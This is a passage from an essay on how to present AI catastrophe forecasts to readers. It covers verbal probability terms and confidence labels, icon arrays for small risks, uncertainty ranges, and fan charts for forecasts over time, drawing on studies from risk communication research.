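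Words also differ in where they direct attention. "There is a small chance of a catastrophe" leads readers to think about how it could happen, while "a catastrophe is unlikely" leads them to think about why it won't. The psychologists Karl Halvor Teigen and Wibecke Brun call this directionality, and they showed in *The directionality of verbal probability expressions* (1999) that it can change decisions. When there was "some possibility" that a treatment would help a patient, about nine in ten people recommended trying it. When it was "quite uncertain" that it would help, only about one in three did, even though people took both phrases to mean a probability of around 30%.

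An author who chooses between "a small chance" and "unlikely" influences readers, even if unintentionally. Presumably, campaigners for AI regulation would prefer "a small chance" and companies that want to avoid regulation would prefer "unlikely", and both could defend their choice as accurate.

Numbers have a weaker form of the same problem, because the author still has to choose which outcome to describe. Mastrandrea and colleagues point out that people react worse to a 10% chance of dying than to a 90% chance of surviving, and suggest giving both. A caption on an AI risk diagram can do this briefly, as in "a 5% chance of catastrophe and a 95% chance of none". This works less well for very small risks, since few readers will get much from "99.92%".

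### Why the IPCC's words suit AI risk badly

The IPCC's lowest term, "exceptionally unlikely", covers probabilities from 0% to 1%, so it describes both a 0.08% risk and a 0.8% risk. The difference matters for a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, or about 820 million people. At 0.08%, the expected number of deaths is at least 0.0008 × 820 million = 656,000. At 0.8%, it is at least 6.56 million.

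"Exceptionally unlikely" correctly describes both LEAP medians for a catastrophe by 2030, 0.08% with slow AI progress and 1% with rapid progress, so the phrase hides the difference between them. Hubinger's "more than 10%" has no good translation, because "unlikely" would add an upper limit of 33% to an estimate that gives only a minimum.

A scale with narrower bands at the bottom would distinguish small probabilities better. The UK government's National Risk Register, which compares dangers such as pandemics and power failures, has separate bands for probabilities below 0.2%, from 0.2% to 1%, and from 1% to 5%, so it puts 0.08% and 0.8% in different bands. But the register labels these bands with numbers, and attaching a new word to each one would bring back the problem that Budescu and colleagues found.

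The IPCC's rules would probably prevent its authors from using a likelihood term for human extinction from AI. When evidence is limited and agreement is low, Mastrandrea and colleagues tell authors to report only that. They also say that authors should have high or very high confidence in any likelihood they give. An author who knows too little to judge shouldn't use "about as likely as not" either, since the phrase means a probability of 33–66%, not "we don't know".

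This is a good argument against presenting 5% as an established fact about AI. A chart can still show that the median expert gave 5%, which is a well-supported survey finding, and label the evidence about the catastrophe itself as limited.

Leaving out whatever authors can't rate with confidence can also cause problems. *Uncertainty* reports that the IPCC's fourth assessment left out rapid ice-sheet flow, although it noted the omission. A town that builds its sea defences for the middle of the projected range may then be unprepared for the top. To prevent this, the 2010 note encourages authors to describe low-probability outcomes with large impacts, and to give figures for them when possible.

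The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment backed by some 30 governments. The first edition, from January 2025, summarised opinion on whether humans could lose control of AI within several years. Some experts considered this implausible, some thought it likely, and others saw a "modest-likelihood risk" that deserved attention because of its severity. The second edition, from February 2026, again described the disagreement in words.

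A reader can't tell from a word like "likely" how far apart the experts' estimates are. A reader who knows the IPCC's scale could also take "likely" to mean at least 66%, which may be higher than the experts intended.

### Showing likelihood and confidence together

A diagram can show both a probability and the quality of the evidence for it. The journalism researcher James Painter, whom Future Earth quotes, thinks readers need both for improbable disasters. Policymakers who hear only "low probability" may stop listening, but they may take more notice if they also hear that scientists have high confidence that the impact would be severe.

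The simplest joint display is a grid. The IPCC puts evidence on one axis and agreement on the other, and shades the cells more strongly towards the corner where both are high. The grid shows how authors reach a level of confidence, but it doesn't show the probability, so readers still have to combine the two themselves.

Fygenson, Padilla and Matzen (2026), in *Mixed Uncertainty in One View*, tested displays that put the two in a single chart. Participants played an electricity grid operator deciding whether to cut the power to prevent strong winds from starting a wildfire. Each chart showed a forecast of wind speed for the next hour, with a shaded band for the 50% interval and a danger line at 50 miles per hour. It also showed the forecasters' confidence as low, high or, in some versions, medium.

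The researchers paid participants a bonus of 5 cents for a correct decision, and deducted 2 cents for cutting the power and 10 cents for leaving it on when the wind crossed the line. If p is the probability of crossing, cutting the power earns 5p − 2 cents on average, and leaving it on earns 5(1 − p) − 10p = 5 − 15p cents. The two are equal when p = 0.35, so participants should have left the power on when the forecast showed a 25% chance of crossing and cut it when the chance was 50%.

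In the first experiment, with 296 people, a caption stating low confidence made people more likely to cut the power when the displayed probability was 25%, but less likely at 50% and 75%. A caption stating high confidence made little difference at most levels. Because the researchers had set the outcomes to match the displayed percentages, the shifts moved people away from the choice with the best payoff. Real forecasts aren't guaranteed to match outcomes in this way, and Fygenson and colleagues leave open how much a forecaster's low confidence *should* change a decision.

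If the same pattern holds for AI, a "low confidence" label may make some readers more willing to support costly safeguards and others less willing. With a forecast of 10%, the label might increase support among readers who would otherwise act only at 20% and reduce it among those who would act at 1%. The label may also have little effect on the smallest estimates, since the caption had no clear effect at 5%, the lowest level above zero in the first experiment.

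The other two experiments, with 314 and 312 people, replaced or supplemented the words with visual signals. Traffic-light colours worked about as well as text, whether they appeared in a small icon below the chart or on the forecast band. So did blurred icons and a more transparent band. With transparent icons or a dark "fog" around the band, low confidence made people more cautious at 5% and 25% than it did in the other designs, but the gap between low and high confidence shrank at 50% and 75%.

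As a compromise, the researchers added fog, a fuzzy grey border that was darkest for low confidence. Blurring the band itself would have made it look wider, and readers would have mistaken weaker confidence for a larger interval. Participants found the fog a less natural sign of uncertainty than the blurred icons but a more natural sign of danger, perhaps because its dark edge looked solid.

Colour has a similar drawback. Participants strongly associated the traffic-light scheme with danger, and Fygenson and colleagues suggest using it to emphasise danger. Using it to show the strength of evidence on an AI risk diagram would be a mistake, because a 0.5% estimate coloured red for lack of support would look more alarming than a well-supported 5% estimate in green.

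Plain text is the safest way to show uncertainty about AI risk, because it affected decisions about as much as most of the visual designs and can explain why confidence is low. "Low confidence" on its own doesn't tell readers what is wrong with the evidence. GRADE, a health research system described in the IPCC background paper, typically considers five possible problems: risk of bias, inconsistent results, indirect evidence, imprecision and publication bias. The main weakness for AI catastrophe is indirect evidence, since everything known about the risk comes from other events, and a designer can say so in a few words. Two levels of confidence may be enough, because a "medium" label had no consistently different effect from a "high" one.

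### A rule for words, numbers or both

The choice depends mainly on whether a forecaster has given a number and how small it is.

| What the forecaster has given | What to print |
|---|---|
| A probability of 1% or more | The number, with a word only if its range stands beside it |
| A probability below 1% | The number alone |
| A range or a lower bound | The range or bound as stated, without a word |
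| No probability | A description of the evidence and of any disagreement |

Confidence belongs on a separate line from the probability, in words, with the reason for it. For the forecasts from the 2022 tournament, a caption could read, "AI experts gave a median 3% chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, and superforecasters gave 0.38%. Evidence is limited because nothing comparable has happened, and agreement is low."

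Words alone are the right choice only when nobody has given a number. If some experts find a loss of control "implausible" and a designer plots their view at 1%, the designer has made up an estimate for them.

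## Drawing one small probability

A diagram can show a forecaster's 5% as a printed number or as an icon array, a grid of identical symbols with a share coloured to match the probability, such as five squares out of 100. Doctors use these grids to explain side effects and survival rates to patients, so most of the evidence about them comes from medicine.

Readers can work out the probability by counting the coloured and blank icons, or judge at a glance how much of the grid is coloured. *Investigating Perceptual Biases in Icon Arrays* (Xiong, Sarvghad and colleagues, 2022) cites research suggesting that judging at a glance is more automatic and takes less effort. Both methods need the blank icons, because without them the reader can see how many icons are coloured but not what proportion they make up.

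### Why the total has to be visible

People often pay attention to the number of cases and ignore the total they come from, a habit called denominator neglect. Yamagishi (1997), in *When a 12.86% mortality is more dangerous than 24.14%*, asked people to rate the riskiness of 11 well-known causes of death, giving the death rates per 100 people or per 10,000. *How to make a risk seem riskier* describes the most striking result, which was that people rated cancer as riskier when told it killed 1,286 people in 10,000 than when told it killed 24.14 in 100, although the first rate is only 12.86%. The effect may depend on how the question is asked, since a similar earlier study by Halpern and colleagues didn't find it.

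Denominator neglect is worse among people who are less comfortable with numbers. *Using Visual Aids to Improve Communication of Risks about Health* describes an experiment in which readers judged a drug's benefit from the number of patients who died. In one version, 5 of 100 treated patients died, compared with 80 of 800 untreated patients, so the drug halved the death rate from 10% to 5%. A reader who compared only the deaths, 5 and 80, would think the drug prevented about 94% of deaths (1 − 5/80). When the numbers appeared without icons, 71% of people with low numeracy and 25% of those with high numeracy overestimated the benefit.

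An icon array makes the total hard to miss. *Beyond Fracture Probability*, an article on explaining the risk of broken bones, reports that icon arrays reduce denominator neglect and help even people with very low numeracy. Bar graphs can also help. *Evidence based risk communication*, a review of 84 articles, found that both icon arrays and bar graphs improved patients' understanding. *Comparing the impact of an icon array versus a bar graph* mentions a survey in which people on Medicaid, the US health insurance scheme for people with low incomes, understood bar graphs better.

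Whether the graphic shows the people who come to no harm matters more. Stone, Sieck and colleagues (2003), in *Foreground:background salience*, tested this in two experiments with 269 and 414 students. They described a toothpaste costing $2.29, with which 30 out of 5,000 users would develop gum disease, and asked what the students would pay for one that cut the number to 15. Some students saw only numbers, some saw a graphic of the people harmed, and others saw a graphic of those people among all 5,000 users.

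| Display | Average price, first experiment | Average price, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers only | $3.39 | $3.23 |
| Graphic of the people harmed (asterisks, then bars) | $3.60 | $3.94 |
| Graphic of the whole group (pie charts, then stacked bars) | $2.99 | $3.12 |

The difference between asterisks and numbers in the first experiment could easily be due to chance. The second experiment found a clear difference, with students who saw bars for only the people harmed offering 22% more than those who saw numbers. Showing the whole group removed the effect. Stone and colleagues think that a picture of the victims draws attention away from the total, although they didn't test attention directly.

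AI risk charts can easily make the same mistake. Suppose a designer draws LEAP's 2030 forecasts, 0.08% for slow progress and 1% for rapid progress, as bars on an axis that stops at 1%. The rapid-progress bar would fill the chart's full height, and the chart would leave out the 99% chance that no such catastrophe happens even with rapid progress.

A full icon array can also change how large a probability seems. Ancker, Benda and colleagues (2025), in *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, reviewed 161 articles on communicating health risks to the public. They found strong evidence that showing icons for only the people harmed makes a probability seem larger than the number alone does, and that showing a full array makes it seem smaller. About half of the comparisons between full arrays and numbers found no difference, so the effect of a full array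 may depend on the size of the risk. Their review of perceptions didn't cover which impression was more accurate.

Printing a figure such as "5 in 100" beside the full array is a good way to avoid the problem. Ancker and colleagues found strong evidence that adding an array to a figure in this form doesn't change how large the risk seems. The form matters because people tend to see "1 in 20" as a larger chance than "5 in 100". Flynn and Li's *How perceptions of low probability risk are influenced* summarizes later work by Stone and others, in which people judged small risks more accurately when the number harmed and the number at risk were both in text or both in graphics.

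### Which icons to use and where to put them

Designers of medical arrays often use human figures, and some evidence supports this choice. *How Should We Communicate Information Regarding Birth Choices to Women?*, a randomised survey, found that people most often read a graphic correctly when it showed 100 human figures, followed by one with 100 circles. The shape seems to have less effect on how big a risk looks. The 2025 review by Ancker and colleagues found in three studies that more lifelike icons did not make risks seem greater, and rated the evidence as strong, though Xiong and colleagues cite research in which they did.

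The position of the coloured icons has a clearer effect on people's estimates. Xiong and colleagues showed 49 students 132 grids of 100 squares, each for one second, and asked what percentage of the grid was black. The students were accurate when the black squares filled the grid from the top, in alternate rows or along the diagonal. They guessed too high when the black squares were in the centre and too low when they were round the edge. With scattered squares, they guessed too high for some percentages and too low for others.

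Scattering also makes differences between risks harder to see. Ancker, Weber and Kukafka (2011), in *Effect of Arrangement of Stick Figures on Estimates of Proportion*, gave 165 people ten seconds to judge each of six unlabelled graphics. People overestimated proportions more when the figures were scattered than when they were grouped, except near 50%. More than a quarter confused two graphics that differed by 11 percentage points. LEAP's six median forecasts of AI catastrophe run from 0.08% to 10%, so an 11-point error could hide every difference between them.

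These studies tested quick estimates made without a printed number. According to the 2025 review, scattering the icons usually made no difference to how large or worrying a risk seemed. It may even help readers understand that the outcome is a matter of chance. *Animated Randomness, Avatars, Movement, and Personalization in Risk Graphics* reports an experiment in which 3,630 adults saw their own risk of heart disease or stroke. Those who watched the affected icons disperse at random had perceptions that better matched their estimated risk. In a printed diagram, a block starting at the top left is the safer choice.

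### Fitting 5% and 0.08% into the same picture

A grid of 100 squares is large enough for five of LEAP's six forecasts, but the smallest forecast needs a grid of 10,000. The table shows how many squares to colour for the 2030 and 2050 forecasts.

| Forecast | Probability | In 100 | In 1,000 | In 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030, slow AI progress | 0.08% | 0.08 | 0.8 | 8 |
| By 2030, rapid AI progress | 1% | 1 | 10 | 100 |
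| By 2050, slow AI progress | 1% | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| By 2050, rapid AI progress | 5% | 5 | 50 | 500 |

The 5% and the 0.08% differ in both the deadline and the speed of AI progress, so a reader who saw them side by side couldn't tell how much of the gap came from faster progress and how much from the extra twenty years. It is better to pair 0.08% with 1%, both for 2030, or 1% with 5%, both for 2050.

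In a grid of 1,000 icons, the 0.08% forecast comes to 0.8 of an icon. Colouring a whole icon would overstate the risk by a quarter, and colouring none would show it as zero. Colouring 0.8 of an icon would be accurate, but few readers would notice that it was incomplete, and it is unclear what part of an icon means when a whole one stands for a catastrophe.

A grid of 10,000 icons avoids fractions, with eight icons coloured, but it needs 100 rows of 100. Each icon would be 1.5 millimetres wide in a 15-centimetre page column and 0.65 millimetres wide on a 6.5-centimetre phone screen. Readers could easily miss the eight icons, and nobody would count the 100 icons in the panel beside them, so the designer has to print both numbers.

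Panels that readers will compare should have the same denominator. If one panel has 50 coloured icons in 1,000 and another has eight in 10,000, someone who compares only the coloured icons will think the first risk is about six times the second, when it is 62.5 times as large (5% ÷ 0.08%). A magnified inset has the same problem, since its icons stand for a different share of the total.

The drawback is that the smallest risk determines the size of every panel. Adding 0.08% to a set of charts changes 5% from five icons in 100 to 500 in 10,000, and Yamagishi's result suggests that the larger count could make the same risk seem worse. A full array should reduce this bias by showing the other 9,500 icons, but the smallest total that gives every forecast at least one whole icon is still a sensible choice. If only one forecast needs a huge grid, the designer could write the 2030 pair in text as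 "8 in 10,000" and "100 in 10,000" and draw the rest.

Extending the deadline is another way to get more icons, but it changes the question. Stone and colleagues describe a 1978 study by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, who told some people that driving without a seatbelt carried a 0.00001 chance of a disabling injury on each trip, and told others that the chance was 0.33 over 50 years of driving. The figures agree if someone makes about 40,000 trips, or a little over two a day, because 1 − 0.99999^40,000 ≈ 0.33. People shown the 50-year figure were more cautious. Similarly, LEAP's forecast for slow progress rises from 0.08% by 2030 to 2% by 2100. The 2% figure fits easily into a grid of 100 but gives little information about the next few years.

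A designer can instead put the forecast beside a **comparison risk**, a more familiar danger that readers can measure it against. But the comparison can make the risk look bigger. Ancker and colleagues found strong evidence that a number line with a logarithmic scale and several comparison risks made a probability seem larger and more worrying than a "1 in X" figure did. The studies added the scale and the comparisons together, so they don't show which caused the effect.

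Comparisons can also distract the people they are meant to help. In the first study in *Risk communication with pictographs* (Hess, Visschers and Siegrist, 2011), people with lower numeracy tended to distinguish a higher probability from a lower one when they had no reference information. People with higher numeracy responded to the probability with or without that information.

Designers can strongly influence readers through their choice of comparison. They could play down AI risk by comparing it with a common danger, or play it up by comparing it with a very rare one. Comparisons can also differ in scale. A person's chance of dying in a car crash is familiar, but a crash kills far fewer people than a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity.

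LEAP's survey allows a fairer comparison, because the same experts also forecast a catastrophe of the same size from any cause. For a world with rapid AI progress, the Forecasting Research Institute reports medians of 10% for an AI catastrophe by 2100 and 15% for one from any cause. In two grids of 100, these are 10 and 15 icons. Labeling the difference of five icons "other causes" would be a mistake, because subtracting medians is as unreliable as dividing them. When the institute calculated AI's share for each expert, the median was 67% with rapid progress and roughly 30% with slow progress.

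### Drawing a range around the number

A fixed number of coloured icons can't show that a forecaster is unsure of the probability. Suppose someone puts the risk "somewhere between 1% and 20%". In a grid of 100 icons, a designer could colour one black and the next 19 grey. The designer could also fade those 19 from black to pale grey, or colour all 20 black and mark the range with arrows.

Recchia, Lawrence and Freeman (2021), in *Investigating the presentation of uncertainty in an icon array*, compared all three methods with plain text in an experiment with 1,300 UK adults. Participants read a fictional woman's genetic test report, which gave her cancer risks as ranges such as "2 to 5 out of 8". People who saw an array remembered the figures slightly better, averaging 3.75 out of 8 compared with 3.15 for text alone, but none of the three methods was clearly best.

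Each method has problems. In interviews before the experiment, one person thought the grey figures were women who hadn't been treated. The arrows made breast cancer seem slightly more likely than text alone did, perhaps because the icons in the uncertain range were solid black. Recchia and colleagues didn't ask how uncertain people thought the risk was, so the better memory scores don't show that anyone understood the range. They cite an earlier study in which more people understood the uncertainty from a description in words than from an array with a gradient.

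A gradient can have an exact meaning, but few readers would guess it. If the icons are numbered from 1 to 100, the darkness of icon *k* can represent the probability that the forecaster, after learning everything anyone could find out in advance, would put the risk at *k*% or more. If every value from 1% to 20% is equally likely, that darkness is (20 − *k*)/19 for *k* from 1 to 20. The first icon is fully black, the tenth is about 53% black and the twentieth is blank.

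An even fade therefore means that the forecaster considers all values in the range equally likely. A forecaster who thinks the answer is probably near 5% needs a different pattern, with dark icons up to about the fourth, a quick fade and then a long pale tail. A designer who applies a standard gradient makes a claim about the forecaster's beliefs, probably without knowing it.

Readers who see only a range make their own assumptions about which values in it are most likely. *At Home on the Range?* (Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory, 2015) reports three studies in which people disagreed about this, whether the range described a probability or an outcome such as temperature. According to the summary in *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, people divided fairly evenly between thinking that all the values were equally likely and thinking that the middle ones were more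 likely. A few thought the two ends were the most likely.

How readers interpret a range of 1% to 20% can change how alarming the forecast seems, even when the average is 10.5% either way. If all values in the range are equally likely, there is a 5/19, or about 26%, chance that the right figure is above 15%. If the likelihood instead rises in a straight line from zero at 1% to a peak at 10.5%, then falls in a straight line to zero at 20%, the chance is about 14%.

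A designer can't rely on an expert audience to interpret a range correctly. Dieckmann and colleagues found that more numerate people were more likely to assume that the middle values were the most likely. *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates* found that highly numerate people made more accurate estimates overall but were more prone to treating the values as about equally likely.

Some readers take one end of a range as the correct figure. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes an early study by Johnson and Slovic about a chemical in drinking water. Respondents read that the most likely cancer risk was 1 in a million, but that it could be as low as zero or as high as 10 in a million. About half of them thought the highest figure was correct.

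*Seeing what you want to see* found in two studies that people's motives and worldviews also influenced which values in an ambiguous range they considered likely. Numeracy didn't explain the effect, which weakened when the researchers made the correct interpretation clear. Shown a range of 1% to 20%, a company opposed to regulation could settle on a risk near 1%, and a campaigner for regulation could settle on 20%.

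People can be too optimistic about a probability even when an icon array shows them the exact number. In *Motivated Interpretations of Survival Rates in Icon Arrays*, Strueder, Park and colleagues (2025) asked 399 American women to imagine having an extremely premature baby. The women saw an array in which 15 or 45 babies in 100 survived, but their gut feelings about their own baby's chances were too optimistic. Asking some of them to restate the figure as their own baby's percentage chance didn't help.

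The same thing can happen when people dislike one of their options. *Predecisional Distortion of Risk Information Seen in Icon Arrays* (Strueder, Park and colleagues, 2026) found that the gap between a 6% and a 3% risk of death seemed larger to people when they already disliked the treatment with the 6% risk. Icon arrays didn't significantly reduce the distortion.

For most AI forecasts, the best approach is to colour icons in a grid to show the forecaster's best estimate and state the range in words beside it. Dieckmann and colleagues found that including a best estimate made people more likely to assume that values in the middle of the range were more probable, so this design suits forecasters who believe that about their own range. The text should also say how likely the range is to contain the right figure. If the forecaster hasn't given a best estimate, the designer should ask for one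 or leave out the grid, because colouring it to the midpoint would show an estimate the forecaster never made.

Two arrays are clearer when the uncertainty depends on one question. A forecaster who thinks the risk is 1% if alignment is easy and 19% if it is hard could colour one square in the first array of 100 and 19 in the second, with the condition written above each. For more complicated beliefs, a quantile dotplot is better than shaded icons. It draws a distribution as a small number of dots, each representing an equal share of the probability.

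### What each icon stands for

In a medical icon array, each icon usually represents a person like the reader, so patients can imagine themselves as one of the figures. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for makers of patient decision aids, recommends wording such as "Every year 10% of those with pre-diabetes will develop diabetes". It warns against "The chance of developing diabetes is 10%", which leaves unclear who the 10% are.

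Showing the risk as five people out of 100 doesn't work for human extinction, because everyone would share the same outcome. If the icons look like people, a reader may think a 5% chance of extinction means that AI is certain to kill 5% of humanity, or about 410 million people. Many people might survive the smaller catastrophe in LEAP's forecast, but they would all be living in the world where it happened.

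The icons therefore have to stand for possible futures. Election journalists already use a display like this, which Xiong and colleagues call a "risk theatre". Their example has 100 seats, 50 blue and 50 red, scattered at random. Readers imagine buying a ticket and finding their seat. A blue seat means the Democratic candidate has won, and a red seat means the Republican has. Each seat represents the result for the whole country, so the display doesn't suggest that different voters get different presidents.

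Xiong and colleagues suggest that a 15% chance may seem less negligible when drawn as seats in a theatre than when written as a number, but they didn't test how the theatre affects people's understanding of elections. Election forecasters also have polls and past results to work from, whereas the probability of an AI disaster is a judgment. The caption has to say so, because an array of AI futures could give the false impression that somebody simulated 100 futures and counted the disasters.

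Plain squares are better than human figures here, even though human figures did well in the survey about birth choices, because a human figure would mislead people before they reached the caption. Here is LEAP's 5% forecast in a grid of 100 squares:

```
■ ■ ■ ■ ■ □ □ □ □ □
□ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □
□ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □
□ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □
□ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □
□ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □
□ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □
□ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □
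□ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □
□ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □
```

> This diagram shows a **5 in 100** chance that AI directly causes a catastrophe by 2050 that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. Each square is a possible future for the whole world, not a person, and only one will happen. The catastrophe happens in the five black squares and not in the other 95. The probability is the median judgment of experts surveyed in May and June 2026, assuming rapid AI progress up to 2030. It doesn't come from counting or simulating futures.

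For a forecast of extinction, the caption should say that the black squares represent outcomes in which everyone dies. If there isn't room for that caption, the designer should print the forecast as a sentence and leave out the grid.

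## Drawing a forecast over time

A grid of squares suits one probability with one deadline. But many AI forecasts follow a quantity through time, such as the length of the tasks that AI can complete, and forecasters become less sure the further ahead they look. Central banks face the same problem when they forecast inflation. Their best-known solution is the fan chart, which surrounds a forecast line with shaded bands that widen with time. Each band covers a stated share of the probability.

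### How a fan chart works

The forecaster first needs a probability distribution for every future date, which can come from running a model many times, from the size of past mistakes or from judgment. To draw a 90% band, the designer marks the value that the outcome has a 5% chance of falling below at each date and the value that it has a 5% chance of exceeding, then joins the marks across dates to form the band's edges. A darker 70% band inside it runs from the 15th percentile to the 85th.

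The bands widen because errors build up. Suppose inflation changes each year by a random amount that is independent of earlier changes and normally distributed with a standard deviation of one percentage point. After *h* years, the total change has a standard deviation of √*h* points, so the 90% band extends about 1.64 × √*h* points on either side of the line. That is 1.6 points after one year and 3.3 after four.

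The 90% band in a fan chart applies to each date separately, not to the whole path. If the errors at three dates were independent, the chance of staying inside the band at all three would be 0.9³, or about 73%. Real errors tend to persist from year to year, which brings the chance closer to 90%, but it remains below 90% even when the fan is perfectly accurate.

### Whether people understand fan charts

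In 2024 Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, reviewed the Bank of England's forecasting and recommended that it drop fan charts. He argued that they "conveyed little useful information" that the Bank couldn't give more directly, and the Bank has since turned towards scenarios. In July 2026, however, the Bank published a staff working paper, *Anchors aweigh?*, in which McMahon, Naylor and colleagues (2026) urge caution about abandoning fan charts. They tested six ways of drawing an inflation forecast and concluded that fan charts were best at conveying the forecast and its uncertainty together.

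The first experiment had 300 members of the British public and 75 experts, including economics PhD students, central bank staff and financial journalists. Each person saw five forecasts for invented economies and could earn a bonus for correct answers. The formats were the fan, a bare line, a pair of dotted lines marking a 99% range, a box-and-whisker plot, a dot plot of nine forecasters' best guesses, and a "speedometer" dial with probabilities printed on it.

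The table shows the share of people who correctly named the most likely value and the share who correctly gave the probability that inflation would be within a certain range. The figures are estimates from the researchers' statistical model. Half of the accuracy score comes from the first question and half from the average of three questions about uncertainty.

| Format | Most likely value, public | Range probability, public | Range probability, experts | Accuracy score, public |
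|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare line | 80% | Under 1% | 0% | 0.61 |
| Fan chart | 79% | 50% | 80% | 0.71 |
| 99% range | 81% | 17% | 6% | 0.64 |
| Dot plot | 78% | Under 1% | 0% | 0.59 |
| Box-and-whisker plot | 74% | 42% | 29% | 0.66 |
| Speedometer | 86% | 42% | 65% | 0.73 |

Fan charts did best on the range question, but the public scored slightly higher on accuracy with the speedometer. The case for the fan chart therefore depends partly on how easy people found it to understand. On a scale from 1 to 7, the public rated the fan chart 4.1 and the speedometer 3.3, while experts rated them 5.8 and 3.4.

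The scores near zero for the bare line and the dot plot seem to reflect what the charts leave out rather than how badly people read them. Neither chart shows probabilities, so the correct answer to the range question is that the chart doesn't provide enough information. Nearly all the experts gave that answer, but their score in the table is still 0%. The formats also showed different intervals (70% and 90% for the fan, 99% for the dotted lines), so a 90% range drawn with dotted lines might have done better than the 99% one.

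Half of the public respondents saw little uncertainty in the bare line, although it gave no information about uncertainty. The other half correctly said they couldn't tell. On the range question, more than three-quarters gave a specific probability for the line and the dot plot, although neither chart provided one.

Dot plots also led many people, including some experts, to think that inflation was fairly certain. Each dot was one forecaster's best guess, so the chart showed how much the forecasters disagreed, not how uncertain inflation was.

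A fan didn't prevent every misreading either. The researchers asked people to complete a sentence about where inflation was heading, and the possible answers said what was "most likely" to happen, what "will definitely" happen, or "don't know". Among the public, 70% chose a "most likely" answer with a bare line and 68% with a fan.

### What happens when the forecast is wrong

McMahon and colleagues' second experiment probably had about 800 participants. The abstract gives 1,600, but according to the paper's text that is the number of observations, and each person went through the experiment twice. Participants saw 12 years of inflation in an invented economy and forecast the next three years. They then saw the central bank's forecast, drawn as a line or a fan, and could revise their own. Next they learned the first year's actual inflation, which differed from the bank's forecast. Finally,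 the bank gave them an updated forecast in the same format.

Before the bank's first forecast, 65% of people had estimates within half a percentage point of the bank's figure for the final year. The forecast raised that share to 90%, the mistake lowered it back to 65%, and the updated forecast raised it to 84%.

At first, people who saw a fan were about 0.03 percentage points further from the bank's forecast than those who saw a line. The fan helped most when inflation came in far too high and moved away from the bank's longer-term forecast. People who had seen a fan then stayed 0.25 points closer to the bank's forecast than those who had seen a line. McMahon and colleagues compare the fan to an insurance policy and estimate that its benefit is around five times as large as its drawback.

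That ratio comes from the kind of mistake for which the fan helped most. Across all mistakes that took inflation away from the bank's longer-term forecast, the benefit was only 0.05 points. The two formats did not clearly differ across mistakes in both directions, or after the bank updated its forecast. The experiment shows that a fan can soften the immediate reaction to a bad surprise, but not that it protects a forecaster's influence for long.

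The researchers also asked for a range that would "almost certainly" contain the true value. Between 65% and 75% of people gave a range narrower than 1.25 points, the width of the middle half of past inflation figures. Some of this overconfidence may come from the payment rules, which gave larger rewards for narrower ranges. Seeing a fan widened people's ranges by only about 0.07 points on average (5.5% of 1.25). Fans with a 90% band had a larger effect than those with a 70% band, so the 90% band is the better choice for a designer who wants readers to expect surprises.

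None of this fully answers Bernanke's objection that the Bank could convey the same information more directly, because the experiments didn't include a sentence such as "inflation has a 90% chance of being between 1% and 4%". McMahon and colleagues leave verbal descriptions for future research. In Savelli and Joslyn's temperature experiment, text prevented a mistake that several changes to the picture did not.

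The results also come from an unusually favourable setting. The bank's forecasts in the second experiment were the best possible given the invented economy, and a 90% fan contained 90% of the simulated outcomes. Nobody can guarantee that a 90% band around a forecast of AI progress will contain the outcome 90% of the time.

### Why a cone looks like a growing storm

Readers can also mistake a widening band for a picture of the thing being forecast. The US National Hurricane Center draws a cone around a storm's forecast path, using its forecast errors from the previous five years. The storm's centre has roughly a two-thirds chance of staying inside the cone. The cone widens because forecasters are less sure where the storm will be in three days than tomorrow, and its width does not show the storm's size.

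*Effects of ensemble and summary displays on interpretations of geospatial uncertainty data* (Padilla, Ruginski and Creem-Regehr, 2017) compared the cone with sampled tracks, thin lines that each show one path the storm might take. In the first experiment, 179 students judged how large or how strong a hurricane would be if it hit an oil rig at a marked point. People who saw the cone expected a larger and stronger storm at the centre of the forecast than people who saw the tracks. When asked afterwards, 70% of the cone group said the display showed the hurricane growing, compared with 39% of the track group.

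This is the deterministic construal error that Savelli and Joslyn found with temperature brackets. Tracks make the error less common because they have no outline to mistake for the storm's edge. They are far from a complete solution, since only 53% of the track group recognised that the forecasters became less certain over time, compared with 39% of the cone group.

Tracks lead readers to pay too much attention to individual lines. The tracks are a computer-generated sample of possible paths, so the exact position of any one line is largely due to chance. The useful information is how densely the lines cover an area.

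In the second experiment, 43 students chose which of two oil rigs, about 100 kilometres apart, would suffer more damage. The right answer was always the rig nearer the centre of the forecast. Students chose the farther rig in 12 of 688 trials when a track crossed the nearer one, and in 304 of 688 when a track crossed the farther one. In the study's statistical model, the probability of choosing the nearer rig was 99.7% in the first case and 64% in the second.

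A third experiment let 35 students answer that the damage would be equal. When a track happened to cross the farther rig, that rig became the most common answer, even though it was wrong. Students chose it 238 times, the nearer rig 182 times and equal damage 140 times.

Charts of AI progress could mislead readers in two ways. If the fan on a chart widens towards 2030, readers might think the danger itself is growing. If the chart instead shows 20 simulated growth paths and one crosses a feared level in 2028, readers may fix on that year, even though another run of the simulation would have put the line elsewhere. Labelling the upper edge of the fan "5% chance of being above this line" might help with the first problem, but designers would need to test it.

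### Counting dots and watching outcomes

To draw a quantile dotplot with *n* equally likely dots, the designer places dot *i* at the value that the outcome has a (*i* − 0.5)/*n* chance of falling at or below. With 20 dots, each represents a 5% probability, and the first and last are at the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles.

*When (ish) is My Bus?* (Kay, Kola and colleagues, 2016) compared dotplots with density plots, which are smooth curves that are highest over the most likely times. The study used predictions of when a bus would arrive, so its results are especially relevant to forecasts of when an AI milestone will arrive. Dotplots reduced the variance of people's probability estimates by a factor of about 1.15. This is a modest gain, since a standard deviation of 10 percentage points with a density plot would fall to about 9.3 with a dotplot.

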